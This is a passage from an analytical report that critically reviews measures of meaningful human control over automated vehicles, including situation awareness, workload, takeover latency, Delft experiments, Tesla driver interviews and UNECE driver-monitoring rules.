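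Eye movements mainly provide evidence about the first of Endsley's levels. A driver can look at a cyclist without noticing her, or notice her without realising that she is about to turn. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports on ten studies that compared eye movements with SAGAT or a variant of it. Only four found a significant correlation for any eye measure, and that is a lenient criterion for the reason Bakdash and colleagues gave. Eye measures also change with workload, emotion and lighting, so a camera that works well in a laboratory may give different values at dusk.

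Asking people how aware they are is easier still, but their ratings mostly don't correlate with SAGAT. Endsley thinks the ratings reflect confidence and workload instead. This makes them especially unsuitable for supervised automation, where a driver may be confident because she hasn't noticed what the car has missed.

### Workload

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, the participant rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, as well as her effort, her frustration and how badly she thinks she did, usually from 0 to 100. In the original version, she also picks the scale that contributed more to her workload from each of the 15 possible pairs. A scale's weight is the number of times she picks it, and the overall score is the weighted average. Many researchers leave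 out the weights and use a plain average.

In a hypothetical example, one driver steers through dense city traffic and another supervises a partly automated car on an empty motorway. Both choose the weights in the second column.

| | Weight | City driver | Motorway supervisor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mental demand | 5 | 80 | 50 |
| Physical demand | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Time pressure | 4 | 75 | 10 |
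| Poor performance | 2 | 30 | 70 |
| Effort | 3 | 75 | 70 |
| Frustration | 1 | 20 | 90 |
| Plain average | | 50 | 50 |
| Weighted average | | 67 | 49 |

The two drivers have the same unweighted average workload, but one is busy and the other is struggling to stay alert and hates it. More automation might help the first driver, while the second might need less. The drivers' weighted scores differ, although a different set of weights could make them equal again.

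Critics have long complained that workload is loosely defined, and the questionnaire combines time pressure, which comes from the task, with the person's own effort and frustration. These often rise together, but not always. If a driver stops trying to follow what is happening at a complicated junction and leaves the driving to the car, her effort falls even though the task is as demanding as before, so her workload score may improve just when she stops supervising.

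Researchers can estimate workload from heartbeats without asking the person being measured. A common measure is SDNN, the standard deviation of the time between normal heartbeats, which tends to fall during mental effort. If the gaps alternate between 950 and 1,050 milliseconds, SDNN is 50 milliseconds. If they alternate between 990 and 1,010, it is 10. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report that SDNN was useful for measuring changes in workload when a car signalled its driver to take over. Their evidence comes from two studies with one participant each, in which the researchers tested themselves because the pandemic had prevented a larger experiment.

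A takeover is also short for a heart measurement, since at 70 beats a minute the heart beats only three or four times in three seconds. *Measuring Situation Awareness* notes that short tasks don't give heart measurements time to settle. It also reports that a higher average heart rate was associated with better SAGAT scores in two of three studies, although heart rate is also linked to workload. A rise in a driver's heart rate could therefore mean that she is more aware of the traffic or that it is overloading her.

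These two readings matter more because awareness and workload don't always move together. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) found in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* that awareness fell by about 20% as workload increased among people using unmanned vehicles for an inspection. Very low workload isn't safe either, since someone with nothing to do may stop paying attention. A measure of control should go up as control improves, but neither higher nor lower workload reliably indicates better control.

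### Intervention latency

Intervention latency can be measured with only a clock, which makes it look like the most objective of the three measures, but it is difficult to decide when to start and stop timing.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) defined take-over time as the time from the car's take-over request, or from the start of a critical event, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They excluded studies in which the event and the request came at different moments, because it was unclear which one the drivers had responded to. In one such study, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request.

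The international standard ISO 21959 defines takeover time as the interval from the takeover request to the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint point out in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026) that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some use the first sign that the driver is physically ready, such as a hand on the wheel. Others use the driver's first conscious input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10%.

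The measured latency of a takeover depends on which events start and stop the clock. Suppose a driver puts her hands on the wheel 1.4 seconds after the takeover request, turns it by 2 degrees at 2.6 seconds and brakes at 3.1. Measured from the request, her latency is 1.4, 2.6 or 3.1 seconds, depending on which action the researcher counts as the response. If the obstacle came into view three seconds before the request and the clock starts then, her latency is 4.4, 5.6 or 6.1 seconds.

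Liang and colleagues prefer the second reading because physical readiness is largely reflexive and barely varies between situations. But a 2-degree turn doesn't prove that a movement was conscious, since a startled driver may jerk the wheel further than that. They also describe the end of this interval as the start of "meaningful human control", but in the Delft theory, control doesn't begin when a driver touches the controls. The car may already have been tracking the relevant people's reasons, and a panicking driver may make it track them less well.

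### What the takeover studies found

Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies with 520 average takeover times. Most came from driving simulators, where takeover times can differ considerably from those on real roads. Drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already taken over earlier in the experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. They were slower if they had been holding a device or doing something that required looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

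The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Much of this variation has little to do with drivers' ability. The slowest average came from an experiment that paired the takeover request with a 60-second countdown, so participants saw no need to hurry. In another experiment, participants who had to brake at a conspicuous red stop sign took 0.87 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore call for research that separates drivers' ability to take over from their motivation to do so.

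A short latency isn't always good. Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and found that drivers with very little time to take over respond quickly but tend to overreact. More time improves the results up to a point, but if the request comes much too early, drivers may treat it as a false alarm or become less alert, and the results get worse again. A car maker could therefore improve its latency score by warning drivers later, even though this would make them less safe.

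Averages also hide the slow drivers, who matter most for safety. If nine drivers take over in two seconds and the tenth needs nine seconds, the average is 2.7 seconds. If the car gives everyone six seconds, one driver in ten is too late, even though the average is well within the limit. Real takeover times are skewed in the same way, with a tail of slow drivers. As Martens and Zhang (2020) put it in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, "Collisions are outliers". They also stress that the meta-analysis covered how soon people took over, not how well. The share of drivers who take over safely in the time available would therefore be more informative than the average.

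Later syntheses haven't produced a standard value, and they differ on some of the causes. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, estimates that alerts shorten takeover time by about 65% and head-up displays by 15%, and that drivers respond about 11% faster with each step up in traffic volume. But in one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with no other task took longer in dense traffic (3.5 seconds) than in light traffic (2.6 seconds). Perhaps traffic makes a takeover more urgent in some scenarios and gives the driver more to check in others. A latency measured in one kind of traffic doesn't necessarily apply in another.

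### Counting what the driver has to do

All these measures describe how a person copes with a task. In *Human behaviour with automated driving systems*, Heikoop, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2019) instead counted what the task requires at each level of automation and presented the result as a quantitative framework for meaningful human control.

They used the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's three types of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as routine steering, needs no conscious attention. Rule-based behaviour applies a remembered rule, such as giving way. Knowledge-based behaviour is working out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, for example when the car starts to slide.

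For manual driving, Heikoop and colleagues extracted 128 skills from a European description of what driving tests should cover and 254 rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic. They found no ready-made list of knowledge-based behaviours, so they compiled 65 from documents on advanced driving courses. For each higher level, they subtracted what the automation takes over and added what it newly demands, such as knowing when it is safe to do something else. At Levels 4 and 5, the counts are largely speculative. The main results for the lower levels are:

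| Behaviours required of the driver | Level 0 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill-based | 128 | 114 | 43–114 |
| Rule-based | 254 | 250 | 66–250 |
| Knowledge-based | 65 | 81 | 34–81 |

The ranges at Level 3 depend on where the automation works. If it can handle only traffic jams, the driver needs everything a Level 2 driver needs. If it works almost everywhere, she needs much less until it signals her to take over, when she suddenly needs the abilities of a manual driver. By then she may be out of practice. Heikoop and colleagues consider her role as a fallback misplaced for this reason, and the table supports their concern.

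The counts are much less useful as quantities. Adding up each column gives 447 behaviours at Level 0 and 445 at Level 2, as if partial automation had changed almost nothing. Checking the oil counts as much as an emergency stop. The totals also depend on how finely the behaviours are divided. *Working towards a Meaningful Transition of Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (Heikoop and Hagenzieker, 2018) counted 64 knowledge-based behaviours in four categories, and the later version has 65 in five. Another team could split defensive driving into ten techniques and get a higher total for the same driver. Heikoop and colleagues acknowledge that some behaviours may deserve more weight than others and that nobody has tested the framework empirically.

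They nevertheless conclude that the current progression through the levels fails the tracking condition, because the car's behaviour no longer varies with the driver's intentions. That doesn't follow from the counts, which include no observations of how any car responds to anyone's reasons. A Level 3 car could give its driver very few tasks and still respond perfectly to her wish to arrive safely. Their conclusion about tracing is more plausible, since designers or control-room operators may be better candidates for responsibility if drivers know less and practise less at higher levels. But a short list of tasks for the driver doesn't show that any designer understands the car and accepts that responsibility. The framework may be most useful for helping researchers decide what to test, including which questions to ask when they freeze a simulation.

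### What the measures can stand for

None of the three measures can detect whether a system tracks anyone's reasons, because all of them describe the person using it. If a manufacturer installs an update that makes its car ignore cyclists, the car's tracking becomes much worse. Until the driver finds out, though, she may see just as much of the road, feel just as busy and respond to takeover requests just as fast as before, which would leave her scores unchanged.

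These measures are more closely connected with tracing. A driver supervising a car needs the practical ability to step in, which she lacks if she doesn't notice the danger or can't act in time. Awareness and latency therefore bear on one part of tracing, at least for people in a supervisory role. Workload is less directly connected, since it may explain why someone was unaware or slow.

Standard SAGAT questions also concern the road rather than the car. A driver may know where every cyclist is and wrongly believe that the car will brake for all of them. Researchers could freeze the simulation and ask whether the car will brake for a particular cyclist, much as Verhagen and colleagues propose for their firefighting robot. The answers would be evidence of whether the driver understands the system. The driver's moral role is harder to examine this way. Correctly saying who would have to answer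 for a collision wouldn't show that the driver accepts that responsibility, and the simulator has no record to check the driver's attitude against. Latency doesn't measure acceptance either, because people can brake quickly without any view about who is responsible, and drivers sometimes react more slowly while feeling more in control.

Two imaginary cases show how widely these measures can differ from actual control. In the first, a driver supervises a car on a road where workers have only partly removed the old lane markings. She answers 95% of SAGAT questions correctly, reports a moderate workload and starts to steer 0.8 seconds after she sees the car drifting towards a barrier. The car misidentifies the old markings as its lane, classifies her steering as an error and overrides it. Unlike a car's refusal to speed for an impatient driver, this override serves nobody's reasons, so tracking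 fails. If the engineers never considered old markings and the driver didn't know that the car could overpower her, tracing fails as well, leaving very little control despite her good scores on all three measures.

In the second case, one operator supervises 20 delivery robots from a control room. She can answer only 30% of questions about their surroundings, reports a high workload and takes 40 seconds to respond to a call for help. But the robots move at walking pace, give way to everyone and stop safely whenever they are uncertain, so her delay only makes a delivery late. Their designers tested how they respond to children, dogs and wheelchairs, know where they fail, keep them away from those places and accept responsibility for them. The operator scores very badly on all three measures, although the robots are under strong human control.

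The second case measures the wrong person, and the designers would do well on a suitable test. That test would have to examine their knowledge of the robots and their acceptance of responsibility rather than their workload and reaction times.

The best defence of these measures is that they can show when someone who was supposed to be in control could not have acted. Santoni de Sio and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for the position of people who are blamed for something they could not control. Suppose a manufacturer names the driver as the responsible person and gives her four seconds to take over. If 60 of 200 drivers in a realistic test need longer, 30% of drivers are given the responsibility without the means to carry it out, and the manufacturer can't defend the arrangement by citing an average of three seconds. This result is a strong reason to reject the claim that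 every driver had control, although faster times would not have established that they did.

When SAGAT is used to judge control, one answer can matter more than the total score. A driver who scored 95% but missed only the cyclist could not deliberately avoid that cyclist. A low total is weak evidence that a driver would have failed, because awareness and performance are only loosely related. Latency is stronger evidence when the time needed exceeds the time available, but only if people were trying to respond quickly. The drivers with the 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds, which doesn't show that they needed more than five.

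Showing convincingly that a driver could not have acted does not establish how she got into that position. If she became inattentive because the car had driven faultlessly for an hour, blaming her seems unfair. If she put on a film despite the manual's instruction to watch the road, her slow reaction results from that choice, as a drunk driver's does from his drinking. A measured delay of nine seconds would be consistent with either explanation.

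## Experiments and interviews designed to measure meaningful human control

Researchers developed measures of awareness, workload and latency for other purposes, but a few teams, mostly at Delft, have designed studies specifically to measure meaningful human control. These studies rely largely on what drivers and operators report, and people can feel in control when they are not.

### Four properties

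Tracking and tracing are too abstract to put in a questionnaire. In 2021, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed four properties that are more concrete, although they meant them for designers. They brainstormed what would help a system meet the two conditions and sorted the ideas into these properties.

| Property | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Moral operational design domain | Someone has specified the situations in which the system can and ought to operate, and it stays within them |
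| Shared representations | People and the automation have compatible pictures of each other and their surroundings |
| Ability and authority | A person's responsibility matches her ability and authority to control the system |
| Links to a responsible person | The system's actions are explicitly linked to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility |

An ordinary operational design domain covers only what the automation can handle, while a moral one also covers what the automation ought to do. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues use the example of a hammer, which can be used as a weapon but ought to be used on nails. Similarly, a car might be able to drive itself down a crowded street outside a school, but its designers could still decide that it shouldn't.

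Some of these properties are hard to turn into questions for a driver. She can't know whether the designers specified a moral domain, for example, so a researcher would have to check their documents. The property of ability and authority compares a driver's responsibility with her control, so a researcher has to measure both. If a driver rates her control at 3 out of 10 and her responsibility at 9, she feels responsible for more than she can control.

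### Catching a robot's mistakes

Verhagen and colleagues describe a firefighting robot that makes routine decisions itself and leaves moral ones, such as whether to risk firefighters' lives to rescue a victim, to a human operator. If the robot misclassifies a moral decision as routine, the operator has to notice and take over. They call it a hit when she does and a miss when she doesn't. If she takes over a decision that was routine, they call it a false alarm.

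Their 2024 paper reports a focus group rather than an experiment with operators. The five experts who assessed the evaluation cascade also spent about an hour and a half debating how to interpret hits and misses. Two thought meaningful human control depends partly on the hit rate, which is the share of moral decisions the machine wrongly kept that the operator takes back. They were much less concerned about how many of the operator's interventions were unnecessary.

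This seems too generous to an operator who constantly intervenes. In an invented example, a robot keeps 100 decisions, of which 20 are really moral and 80 are routine.

| | Operator A | Operator B | Operator C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral decisions she takes back | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Routine decisions she takes back | 42 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 80 of 80 |
| Hit rate | 90% | 50% | 100% |
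| Interventions that were necessary | 30% | 100% | 20% |

Operator C has a perfect hit rate because she takes back every decision, just as the car scored well by always waiting behind the cyclist. She may have no idea which decisions are moral. Operator B never mistakes a routine decision for a moral one, but she leaves half of the moral decisions to the robot. The hit rate is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a human makes the moral decisions, but a poor measure of whether she understands the robot. Unnecessary interventions also take time, and all five experts regarded misses caused by overload as a sign that control is lacking.

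The experts wanted to know why an operator had failed to notice that a decision involved a moral choice, since the failure alone doesn't show its cause. If the robot gave her no means of noticing, she should not be held responsible. The designer may be responsible instead, or nobody may be. The experts also warned against inferring control from a single result, because a person in full control can still make a bad decision. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose interviewing operators after a simulation as well as counting what they do.

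An earlier method measures people's experience separately from the system's behaviour. Researchers asked people to rate eight statements about matters such as time pressure, responsibility and how comfortable they were with their decisions. They also measured whether the system's behaviour complied with ethical guidelines and moral values. With separate measures, researchers can identify a person who feels in control of a system that is behaving badly.

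### Steering with a faulty car

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) collected ratings and behavioural data from the same drivers in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. They recruited 24 people aged 23 to 36, mostly from the university, and gave them a virtual reality headset and a steering wheel that could push back. The simulated car travelled along a rural road at a constant 50 km/h, and participants could only steer. In each trial, they had to overtake nine slower road users while avoiding oncoming traffic.

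After one trial of manual driving, each participant completed eight automated trials, four with shared steering and four with traded steering. In shared steering, the driver and the automation apply force to the wheel at the same time. In traded steering, the automation releases the wheel as soon as the driver applies more than a small force, and gradually takes over again once the driver has eased off for a second.

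In every automated trial, the automation steered towards a motorcycle without warning, as if it had not detected it. The motorcycle's position varied, but the participants knew that the system could make such errors and that they had to intervene. They may have been more alert than drivers who have seen a car work perfectly for months.

After each automated trial, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10. Five came from the four properties, and the other two concerned safety and trust. There was no statement about the moral domain, because it was the same for both kinds of steering. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the ratings and the participants' behaviour:

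| What participants rated | Property | Behaviour expected with higher ratings | Prediction confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Having sufficient control | Ability and authority | Faster reactions, lower peak steering force, fewer steering reversals, a smoother path, a longer time to collision | None |
| The car understanding the driver | Shared representations | Less steering conflict, fewer takeovers | Less steering conflict |
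| The driver understanding the car | Shared representations | Less steering conflict, fewer steering reversals | None |
| Working together | Shared representations | Less steering conflict, lower peak steering force, fewer steering reversals, fewer takeovers | None |
| Feeling responsible | Links to a responsible person | More takeovers, a larger deviation from the automation's path | None |

Steering conflict measures how hard the driver and the automation push against each other. The researchers multiply the two turning forces, ignoring very small ones, if they have opposite directions, and otherwise score the conflict as zero. For example, if the driver pushes left with a force of 1 and the car pushes right with a force of 2, the conflict is 2.

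For each rating, the researchers fitted a regression that estimates how the rating changes with one kind of behaviour when the other kinds and the steering mode stay the same. The regression also accounts for some people giving higher ratings than others. The only confirmed prediction was that more steering conflict went with a weaker feeling that the car understood the driver (slope −0.34). Slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control (slope 0.24), a link that was also statistically significant but the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

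If no real links existed and the 15 tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 0.05 threshold would be 54%. Dividing the threshold by 15, a common and rather strict correction, lowers it to 0.0033. The link with steering conflict (p = 0.001) remains significant after this correction, but the link with reaction time (p = 0.014) does not.

The other 13 predictions may have failed because the sample was small, or because most of the measures cover a whole trial of about 103 seconds, while the dangerous moment lasts only a few seconds. Participants often commented on particular moments, such as the car returning to its lane too early. George and colleagues therefore recommend measuring behaviour around such events.

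### Feeling understood and feeling in control

The confirmed link gives less support for measuring tracking than it appears to, because the automation could not have understood the driver. It followed a prerecorded path with fixed settings and never adapted to anyone. George and colleagues conclude that people can feel understood by a car that merely avoids pushing against them, and that designers could produce this feeling by carefully tuning the steering.

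The car responded to the driver's hands, especially in traded steering, where the automation released the wheel, but the automation's plan never changed in response to her reasons. A manufacturer could weaken the automation's push on the wheel, and drivers might rate the car as more understanding even though it still headed for the motorcycle. George and colleagues suggest that manufacturers could use experiments of this kind as evidence when seeking approval for a car. A regulator would then need more evidence than the ratings, because a manufacturer can improve them without improving the tracking.

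Slower reactions also went with a stronger sense of control, which is harder to explain. George and colleagues first consider whether drivers who feel in control become complacent and react late. They object that shared steering had both the higher control ratings and the faster reactions, the opposite of what complacency would produce. This objection isn't decisive, because the slope of 0.24 comes from a regression that holds the steering mode constant. Complacent drivers could react later within each mode even if shared steering made everyone faster.

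Their other explanation is that a driver who reacts early needs only a small correction, while one who reacts late needs a large one and so feels that she is doing more. People also tend to perceive their own actions as weaker than they are, so they might hardly notice a small correction. In shared steering, more conflict was associated with a stronger sense of control, an exploratory result that fits this explanation. A driver making a large correction would presumably also push harder, but peak steering force had no clear link with sense of control. However, the peak was taken over the whole trial, so it may have occurred during some other manoeuvre.

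Under either explanation, the rating is a poor measure of actual control. Drivers who react later tend to give higher ratings, even though, all else being equal, they have less time to avoid the motorcycle. George and colleagues acknowledge that drivers may feel in control when their real ability or authority is limited.

The comparison between the two kinds of steering looks more consistent. Participants reacted faster, used less peak force and took over more often in shared steering than in traded steering. Exploratory results also suggest that they felt more in control, understood the car better and felt more as if they were working with it. But the researchers measured some of this behaviour differently in the two modes, which may account for part of the difference. They timed reactions from the start of the automation's manoeuvre to the onset of steering conflict in shared steering,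 but to the change of authority in traded steering. Two pushes against the car half a second apart could also count as two takeovers in shared steering but would count as one in traded steering, because the automation would still be off at the second push.

Participants rated their responsibility fairly high in both modes. George and colleagues think that telling participants they were responsible was enough to make them accept responsibility, even though the system's faults might have prevented them from fulfilling it. That is plausible, but participants could also have given high ratings because they remembered their instructions. They rated whether they felt responsible "for the driving task", which could refer to their job, their causal contribution or their moral responsibility. The researchers used one statement because several might have confused people, and relied on written comments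 after the experiment to clarify what participants meant.

Two coders initially interpreted the participants' comments rather differently. Some participants mentioned moral or legal accountability. One felt more responsible because the system was new and hard to trust. Monotonous driving made participants feel less responsible, and one felt less responsible when the steering wheel forced certain moves. Because distrust can also raise responsibility ratings, a high rating does not necessarily reflect well on the car.

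### What Tesla drivers said

Interviews can reveal how people use automation over months rather than minutes. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, reanalysed 99 interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta, both partial automation despite the second name, after excluding four in German from the original 103. The interviews date from 2023 or earlier, so the faults that drivers described may not exist in current software. Nordhoff had collected them to study how automation disengages, and nobody had asked the drivers about meaningful human control as such.

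Suryana and colleagues assessed tracking against the safety expectations of drivers and of the manufacturer. They searched the transcripts for passages about automatic emergency braking, collision warnings, lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring, and judged each passage against both sets of expectations. They counted the manufacturer's expectations as tracked if the feature behaved as Tesla's website describes, and the driver's as tracked if she expressed trust or a feeling of safety.

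| Behaves as Tesla describes | Driver feels safe or trusts it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | The car brakes for a vehicle whose sudden stop the driver had missed |
| Yes | No | The car warns and brakes for a turning vehicle about 200 metres away |
| No | No | The car brakes for an obstacle that isn't there |
| No | Yes | No examples in the interviews |

Lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring did best, with more than 80% of mentions positive on both counts. One driver who is blind on his right side valued the display of nearby vehicles. Emergency braking and collision warnings had prevented crashes, but drivers also complained that the systems missed debris and braked for no reason.

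These percentages count what people mentioned, not how often the features worked. A driver may describe one frightening failure and never mention many uneventful trips. Using Tesla's own description as the standard is also questionable, because a manufacturer could get a better tracking score by promising less. For example, if Tesla stated on its website that emergency braking sometimes activates when nothing is there, that behavior would match the description.

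Some of the judgements were unclear. One driver reported that the car stayed in a lane that had become a turning lane and drove straight on. Suryana and colleagues write that lane keeping was still functioning as intended, since the car stayed in its lane, but they classify the case as a failure to function as intended. Someone else could accept the driver's account and still classify the case the other way.

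An earlier analysis of the same interviews reached a different result about feeling safe when the car gets something wrong. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, looked at accelerating, braking, changing lanes and keeping to a lane. They judged whether the car did what the driver wanted and, separately, whether the driver expressed a feeling of safety or trust. Adding up the four tasks gives these totals:

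| Driver's perception | Mentions in which the car tracked the driver's reasons | Mentions in which it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 41 | 13 |
| Unsafe | 0 | 37 |
| Trust | 22 | 2 |
| Lack of trust | 1 | 9 |

Every mention of feeling unsafe came with a description of a tracking failure, but so did 13 of the 54 mentions of feeling safe. Feeling unsafe therefore looks like better evidence of bad tracking than feeling safe is of good tracking. The judgements of safety and tracking are not independent, though, because both come from the driver's account, and a frightened driver is likely to describe the car's behaviour as wrong.

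Some drivers felt safe because they could correct the car themselves. One said that when the car was too slow to brake for a stop sign, he braked, and he never felt unsafe. He felt safe because he trusted his own supervision rather than the car's response to his reasons. The 2025 analysis still uses perceived safety and trust as a sign that the car tracks the driver's expectations. Its tracking score therefore includes a feeling that, according to the 2024 analysis, can occur without tracking.

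In another case, whether the car tracked the driver's reasons depends on which reason is chosen. The driver was impressed when Autopilot moved into a lane that did not yet look faster but became so about ten seconds later. The 2024 analysis treats this as a failure to track his reasons, which is right if the relevant reason was his immediate judgement about lanes. But if it was his wish to make good progress, which is more distal on the proximity scale, the car tracked his reason better than he could have.

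### Following the instructions

Suryana and colleagues took their criteria for tracing from Tesla's instructions to drivers in the beta programme. The knowledge criterion covers staying alert and keeping both hands on the wheel. Capability means being ready to correct the car, and moral awareness means accepting responsibility for operating it.

Thirty-nine drivers mentioned keeping both hands on the wheel, and 13 mentioned keeping only one hand on it. Some of the one-handed drivers wanted just enough weight on the wheel to avoid a warning. Drivers trusted Autopilot more than Full Self-Driving Beta, and were generally more alert and readier to step in when using the Beta. Some paid less attention on familiar motorways. Nineteen agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility, and one said he would lose in court if he blamed Autopilot.

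Suryana and colleagues conclude that neither system fully satisfies meaningful human control. Their evidence clearly supports the narrower claim that drivers don't always supervise as Tesla requires. But the criteria mostly measure whether drivers follow instructions, which is easier to ask about than whether they understand what the car can do. A driver could keep both hands on the wheel on every trip and still believe that the cameras never miss anything, while another who rests one hand on it may know exactly where the system fails.

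The researchers considered only drivers when they assessed tracing, because Tesla makes drivers responsible. But a company can't settle who meets the tracing condition by assigning responsibility to its customers. Interviews with Tesla's engineers might have revealed someone who meets it, or a second group that considers somebody else responsible.

The agreement about responsibility is also weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers kept a category of answers only if at least five drivers mentioned it, so if four drivers had denied being responsible, their view would not have appeared. The 19 drivers who agreed were also fewer than a fifth of the 99, although the others' silence does not mean that they disagreed.

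Drivers' reliance on Autopilot also means that tracking and tracing scores may not rise together. The better a car tracks its driver's reasons, the more she may trust it and the less she may watch the road. An update that makes the car less reliable could therefore raise her tracing score by making her more alert and feel more responsible, even though she would prefer not to need the extra vigilance.

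### What people can report about their responsibility

Self-report is most useful for finding out whether people are aware that they are responsible, which reaction times and knowledge tests cannot reveal. But the answers can be unreliable. A Tesla driver who has repeatedly agreed to remain responsible may hesitate to say on a recorded video call that she blames the car. Denying responsibility is therefore probably more informative than accepting it. If a company holds drivers responsible and many of them say they are not, something is clearly wrong with tracing.

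George and colleagues point out that the property of links to a responsible person has two sides. The forward link is a person's awareness of her responsibility, and the backward link is the possibility of tracing responsibility for the system's behaviour to someone. Their responsibility rating covers only the forward link. To establish the backward link, an investigator would have to find out who designed the system, what they knew about its faults and who could have prevented the harm. A driver usually can't answer these questions.

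The participants in the experiment felt responsible for driving, but the researchers had programmed the car to head for a motorcycle in every automated trial and knew exactly when it would do so. If a similar fault caused a real crash, investigators would want to find the people who had introduced it. They could not identify those people from the drivers' ratings, even if every driver had rated her own responsibility a 10.

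## Driver monitoring as a live measure in cars on the road

Experiments and interviews cover a few dozen drivers at a time, but driver monitoring measures drivers on every trip. Sensors and software estimate whether a driver is attentive, and the car warns her if she seems inattentive. Regulators have given this measure exact thresholds, which most measures connected with human control lack.

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which writes most of Europe's technical rules for vehicles, covers partial automation in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024). UNECE accepts that a car may not recognise every condition it can't handle, or follow every country's traffic rules, and relies on the driver to stay involved and compensate. Drivers tend to supervise less as they come to trust a good system, so the regulation requires the car to monitor them.

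### From sensor to safe stop

The older kind of sensor measures torque, the turning force on the steering wheel. A hand on the wheel slightly resists its movements, so a small force suggests that someone is holding it. But on a long straight road, a driver with both hands resting lightly on the wheel may exert too little force and get a warning. Mütze (2024) points out in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that in some cars, a weight attached to the wheel exerts enough force to prevent the warning. Touch sensors in the rim come closer to detecting hands, but they can't distinguish a hand that is ready to steer from one merely resting there.

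Cameras film the driver's face, usually in infrared light so that they also work at night. The software locates the eyes and other features, and estimates the direction of the head and gaze. It can measure how far the eyelids are open, since long closures suggest sleepiness. UNECE requires the software to use gaze, but lets it use head posture when it can't determine the gaze or when the head reveals a lapse in attention sooner. Head posture is a cruder sign, because a driver can face forwards while looking down at a phone. Mütze, the automation expert of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, doubts that the cameras work equally well for all kinds of people and in all conditions. If they don't, two equally attentive drivers could get different results.

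Some cars combine both kinds of sensor. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways. According to AutoTechInsight's *Ford gets regulatory nod to use BlueCruise technology in Germany*, the German authorities considered an infrared camera behind the steering wheel an important requirement. In slides for Ford, Nold (2023) presents torque sensing plus gaze monitoring as equal in safety to the older rules, which required drivers to hold the wheel.

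To turn these estimates into a verdict, the software needs a map of where a driver may look and a clock. Under Regulation 171, a driver is visually disengaged when her gaze or head points away from every area that is currently relevant to driving. The manufacturer specifies these areas, which might include the road ahead and the mirrors, but may not count the dashboard. At speeds above 10 km/h, the clock then sets off a series of warnings. Adding up the regulation's limits gives the latest time at which each step must begin:

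| Step | Eyes off the road | Hands off the wheel, eyes on the road |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Stronger warning, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Instruction to take control | 13 seconds | |
| Start of a safe stop | 18 seconds | 30 seconds |

At 120 km/h, a car travels 600 metres in 18 seconds. Manufacturers may warn drivers earlier or skip steps. The previous rules, in UN Regulation 79, required monitoring of only the driver's hands. According to Mütze, a driver could let go of the wheel for a minute, which is two kilometres at 120 km/h, before the system switched off.

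If the driver still doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. Cars that can propose lane changes must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane on a motorway, where this is possible and safe. If a driver's inattention sets off more than one such response, the system must lock her out until she next starts the car. This penalty is mild, since she could pull into a service station, restart the car and turn the system on again. Manufacturers may impose longer lockouts.

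### What counts as engaged

Regulation 171 covers only Level 2 cars. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping at Level 3, so the car must check whether the driver is available to take over rather than whether she is watching. The European Union also requires a distraction warning in new cars, with or without automation. In 2026, UNECE's members adopted an international version of this requirement by 35 votes to none (GlobalAutoRegs, *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*). Euro NCAP in Europe and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in the United States, which rate cars for consumers, have their own criteria.

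| Rule or rating | When a driver counts as engaged |
| --- | --- |
| UN Regulation 79 | She has held the wheel within the last 15 seconds |
| UN Regulation 171, original version | She holds the wheel and looks at areas relevant to driving, with no lapse longer than 5 seconds (10 for the hands if her eyes stay on the road) |
| EU distraction warning | She doesn't look towards her lap or feet for more than 3.5 seconds above 50 km/h, or 6 seconds at 20 to 50 km/h |
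| UN Regulation 157 | She has shown at least two signs of being available, such as blinking or using the controls, within the last 30 seconds |
| Euro NCAP, 2023 protocol | She never looks away for 3 seconds at once, or for a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| IIHS | Her head or eyes are directed at the road, and her hands are on the wheel or ready to take it |

The EU figures are Mütze's, and he adds that the 3.5 seconds can grow by another 1.5 in exceptional situations.

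A driver who has one hand on the wheel and is watching a film on the central screen counts as engaged under Regulation 79, which doesn't cover where she looks, and under the EU's minimum requirements, which don't cover looking at the dashboard. Regulation 171 requires the car to warn her after five seconds. Under Regulation 157 she counts as available, which is reasonable because a Level 3 car doesn't need her to watch the road. A second driver who looks straight ahead with both hands on the wheel while thinking about her tax return passes every test in the table.

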